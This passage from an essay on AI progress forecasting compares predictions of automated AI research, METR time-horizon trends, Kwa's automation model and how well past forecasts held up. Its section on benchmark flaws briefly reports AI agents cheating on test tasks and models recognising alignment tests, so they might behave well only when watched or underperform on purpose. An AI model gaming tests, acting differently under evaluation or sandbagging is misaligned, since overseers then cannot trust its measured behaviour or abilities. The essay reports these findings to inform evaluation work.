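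Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick and cheap. They expect agents to do less well in pre-training, where testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. If so, an AI company could see large gains from AI in some teams and few in others. The apple-picking model leaves out the shortage of computing power, and its authors call the importance of that shortage arguable.

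Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can get around the shortage by becoming more efficient. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil describes a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, and better AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI. The cycle continues until it has produced perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil finds the evidence for this insufficient and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%.

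That doubt applies to a later step than Hilton's. AI could learn to do everything a human AI researcher does, and progress could still depend on experiments it lacks the resources to run. Results in mathematics might then correctly predict automated AI research, but the acceleration that people want to be warned about wouldn't follow.

Models are also limited in choosing problems. In *The short age of dragon riders*, the physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) reports that since about August, public models with suitable software around them have been stronger than most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks. But Tilloy finds them worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions and escaping dead ends. This is one physicist's experience, but it closely matches the shadow evaluation. Tilloy doesn't expect the weakness to last, because models can keep improving by solving new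 checkable tasks. That assumes practice on checkable tasks teaches good judgment, which Hilton's argument gives reason to doubt.

An AI company can work around its agents' poor judgment by letting people choose the problems. The agents would then speed up research without automating it in the strict sense, and those people could become the bottleneck.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI discovers drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials will still take years. This limit seems much weaker for AI research. A company automating its own laboratory doesn't have to wait for patients or regulators, and can reorganize its staff when it likes. So their argument about society could be right even if AI research speeds up sharply.

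### What each position predicts

| Position | Order of events | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Mathematics, then AI research, then every other field | Months to a couple of years for AI research; everything by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated AI research, then AI that beats experts everywhere | The first slightly more likely than not in 2027, with rapid progress afterwards |
| Hilton | Mathematics, then most office work; no forecast for AI research | A gap of several years |
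| Cunningham and Shetty | A jump with each generation of agents, with people still finding the deeper ideas | No dates; progress sustains itself only if each gain produces a larger one |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Verifiable tasks, then open-ended research, with social change slower than capabilities | No dates |
| Erdil | Steady gains, probably without an explosion | Median of 2040 for full automation |

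Mowshowitz's forecast is close to Kokotajlo's but less confident. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI in 2027 that can take over AI research somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow development down. Both expect little time between that system and one that outperforms people at everything else. If they are right, results in mathematics may be the last clear public warning, because the next milestone would happen inside a company.

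Some of these predictions can already be checked. AI did become extremely strong at mathematics before it could do most office work, as Hilton expected, but this doesn't count against Patel, whose argument also requires mathematics to come first. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, while AI still can't handle the most important parts of training alone, fits the reply to Hilton particularly well. It also fits the apple-picking model if new generations of agents arrive quickly enough to make separate jumps look like steady acceleration.

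The low scores on InnovationEval and the shadow evaluation currently favor Kapoor and colleagues' view over the shortest forecasts. But these scores reflect only current models, and Patel's forecast allows a couple of years. If scores stay low through 2027 while AI goes on solving famous mathematical problems, that would be strong evidence that mathematical ability and AI research ability are separate. A jump in scores with the next models would suggest that AI research ability had been only slightly behind.

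Other predictions can be checked in the same year. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at unfamiliar games would also count as evidence on one of Patel's proposed measures of general ability. Kokotajlo's forecast runs the greatest risk of being publicly wrong, because it gives slightly better than even odds that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027.

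## Comparison with forecasts built on benchmarks

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, originally built the model behind Kokotajlo's forecasts on METR's time horizon benchmark. People were already using such benchmarks to predict automated AI research when the first major novel results appeared, so those results are useful as early warning only if they add information the benchmarks don't provide.

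### From task lengths to a date

Most benchmark scores are hard to project far ahead. A score can't rise above 100%, and as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge the AI systems of 2035. To get around this, METR measured difficulty by how long a task takes people, which has no upper limit.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time $t$ and the agent's horizon is $h$, the curve has the form

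$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people timed are new to each task. A two-hour horizon therefore covers tasks that would take a new hire two hours, though someone who knows the project may need much less time.

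The next step is to plot horizons against models' release dates and measure how fast the horizons double. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

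Suppose that a work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours on the day of the update. A work year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it takes

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{40} \approx 5.6$$

doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 20 months, which gives July 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and targets.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
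|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | July 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | November 2028 | November 2029 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | July 2029 | February 2030 | September 2031 |

Using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest delays a one-year horizon by 16 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, gave a reason to expect slower growth. Companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and they couldn't sustain that rate once it made up a sizable share of their computing budgets. But the post put horizon growth at the time at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

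An error in the starting point matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest pace.

#### How long a horizon is long enough

A forecaster can't determine from the fitted trend which row of the table corresponds to automated AI research. The AI Futures Project used horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet this definition without being any good at choosing what to research. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated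 Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to METR's January data.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes.

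A bigger problem is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the leading model on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, and OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes. Naam derived the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's own tests of those models, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on delegated work, far short of a week.

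A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would add about a year and a half to any date in the table's first column. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. METR's tasks, by contrast, all have a known solution or at least an expert's estimate of how long a solution should take.

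### Kwa's model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a forecast from an eight-parameter model that starts from the share of AI research tasks that AI can already do and doesn't use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought horizons were too poorly defined to settle that parameter.

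Call that share $f$. It depends on effective compute $E$, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks is

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{1/2}}\right)^{v},$$

where $E_{1/2}$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ measures how readily greater capability turns into automation. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa also assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that only the remaining human work takes time, so researchers speed up by a factor of $1/(1-f)$.

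Kwa assumed that $f$ was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year. Take middle values of $f = 0.375$, a ratio of 0.6, and $v = 0.35$. Automating 99% of tasks means a ratio of 99, which takes

$$\frac{\ln(99/0.6)}{0.35 \times \ln 13} \approx 5.7 \text{ years},$$

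or until autumn 2031. The full simulation varies all the assumptions, slows the growth of compute after 2029 and lets automation speed up research. Kwa gives its median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. With the values of $v$ at the ends of Kwa's range, the simple calculation gives the end of 2028 and spring 2034, so this forecast also depends heavily on how capability translates into automation.

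METR's list of research notes contains no revised version of the model as of mid-November, but Kwa's July calculation for Anthropic, published by METR (2026), suggests a revision. It gives an uplift of about 2.8 if researchers spend half their time coding, whereas the February model assumed an uplift of 1.33 to 2 in January. In the model, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an $f$ of about 64%. Starting the simple calculation from that value in July 2026 gives a date of the end of 2030, less than a year sooner.

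Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. Nobody can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Kwa still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

### What goes wrong with benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, has two of the most common benchmark faults. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A model can also pass a faulty test by remembering the original fix, so high scores may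 reflect memory more than skill.

A change can also pass the tests without being good. In March, METR reported that maintainers would not have merged about half of the test-passing changes by recent AI agents. Naam describes this sort of gap. The figure somewhat overstates the agents' weakness, because human programmers usually get comments on a rejected change and a chance to improve it.

Saturation has been a serious problem for time horizons themselves. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models could already do most of the set. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the January rate. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting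 one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

Agents can also cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR checks suspicious runs by hand, which is one reason an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, models are getting better at recognizing tests. In a METR note of 16 November, AI agents explored 19 alignment tests, which check how a model behaves, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This matters most for alignment tests, where a model might behave well only because it knows it is being tested. It could also affect capability scores if a model had a reason to do badly.

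### How the forecasts did

On 24 October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

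Todd's worst benchmark forecast was for the original FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with known answers that a program can check. In August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step. If capability improves steadily, that doubling takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, at least while scores are low.

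Other forecasters also predicted scores on the same benchmark, FrontierMath, accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's main error was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median forecast was 62% and models reached 82%.

Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. AI 2027 had assumed rapid acceleration and overestimated progress, but most forecasts that assumed a return to the old trend underestimated it. All of these forecasts cover the same 18 months, so Todd's many underestimates may reflect a single mistake about the trend that affected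 every benchmark. They are weak evidence that forecasters will also underestimate progress over the next 18 months.

#### Forecasts about discoveries

Forecasts of discoveries were much less accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium kind was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the researchers' estimate was about 28 years too late, while Todd's FrontierMath forecast was a little over three years too late. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected something like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

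In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would still not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025. The AI would have to work autonomously and cost no more than human experts, and Litt would judge the quality of the papers. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if Litt thought the chance of losing was below 25%. In February 2026, Litt wrote in the essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* of expecting to lose. This was three months before the unit distance result, so Litt changed position without waiting for a famous problem to be solved.

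A bet like this avoids most of the faults of benchmarks, since nobody can train a model on the best papers of the future. But it needs a human judge, may take years to settle, and produces only one data point. Its conditions about autonomy and cost are also hard for outsiders to check, as the accounts of OpenAI's August results show.

In January 2026, before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra forecast both a benchmark result and a mathematical one. Cotra's median for the longest software horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered this much too conservative by 5 March. The forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal held until the summer. In *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes first deciding that this forecast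 had clearly failed and then finding the case more ambiguous. The benchmark gave a signal several months earlier, even though its confidence interval was very wide.

### The two kinds of indicator compared

| | Benchmarks, especially time horizons | Novel results in adversarially checked fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of faking | Moderate: developers can train for a test, and agents can cheat | Hard to fake the result, easier to understate human help |
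| Contamination | Likely once tasks are public | The answer can't be in the training data, but the ideas can |
| Frequency of readings | METR published new horizons on 15 dates from March 2025 to May 2026 | Irregular, with hundreds at once in October 2026 |
| Ability to extrapolate | Good for the horizon, poor for what it implies about research | Poor: results have no common scale, and easy problems may run out |
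| Cost | One to two weeks per model, plus pay for the people who set the human times | About $200 to $2.7 million per result in mathematics, without failures; checking can take months |
| Lead time | Trend public since March 2025, but projected dates differ by years | Major mathematical results only since May 2026, with no agreed way to derive a date |

Forecasters can plot METR's time horizons and project the trend, but readers have to trust that METR's tasks resemble research. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would itself be research, so readers wouldn't have to make that assumption, but forecasters can't fit a trend to a single result.

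The table's row on frequency does not show a gap in METR's measurements. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In October its page still gave no horizon for several newer models. The unit distance result, the attack on HAWK and the Navier–Stokes solution all came out in the months between. These discoveries gave some idea of how far models had passed the upper limit of the best-known benchmark of AI progress, which could show only that they had passed it.

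### Which moved first

| Sign | When it first moved |
|---|---|
| Time horizons | METR suggested in March 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024, from only six data points |
| Previously unknown flaws in real software | Summer 2025, with Xbow and DARPA's final |
| FrontierMath | During 2025, from 2% to 40.7% |
| New proofs for minor Erdős problems | January 2026 |
| A famous open problem | May 2026 |
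| A practical attack on a small version of a proposed signature standard | July 2026 |

In mathematics, benchmark progress clearly came first, with FrontierMath scores passing 40% about five months before the unit distance result. The order is less clear in software, because the systems in DARPA's contest were already finding previously unknown flaws in August 2025. But time horizons were growing quickly by then, and Cybench scores rose far beyond expectations in the same year. Novel results were therefore not an earlier sign of progress than benchmarks.

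Neither the new results nor the benchmark trends came long before changes in AI research itself. Anthropic's code output per contributor had more than doubled by the last quarter of 2025, months before any famous problem was solved with AI. Only the discovery of software flaws and the early suggestion that time horizons were growing faster clearly came before that increase.

The discoveries did answer a question that benchmarks had left open, which was whether AI that could solve hard problems with known answers could also have new insights. Todd had expected a large gap between the two abilities, so a rising FrontierMath score didn't lead to a higher estimate for a Millennium Problem. After May 2026, that expectation was hard to defend in mathematics. Anyone who had dismissed the scores as memory or test-taking skill had good reason to take them more seriously, and recent changes of mind,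 including Patel's, were largely due to the results in mathematics.

For AI research, the comparable doubt is about models' judgment, which benchmarks can test but proofs and cipher attacks don't. METR's November update includes open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests depend on human opinion, so their results are easier to dispute than a recovered key. But designing useful evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, and a forecaster would learn more about that work from a model that could do it reliably than from another settled conjecture.
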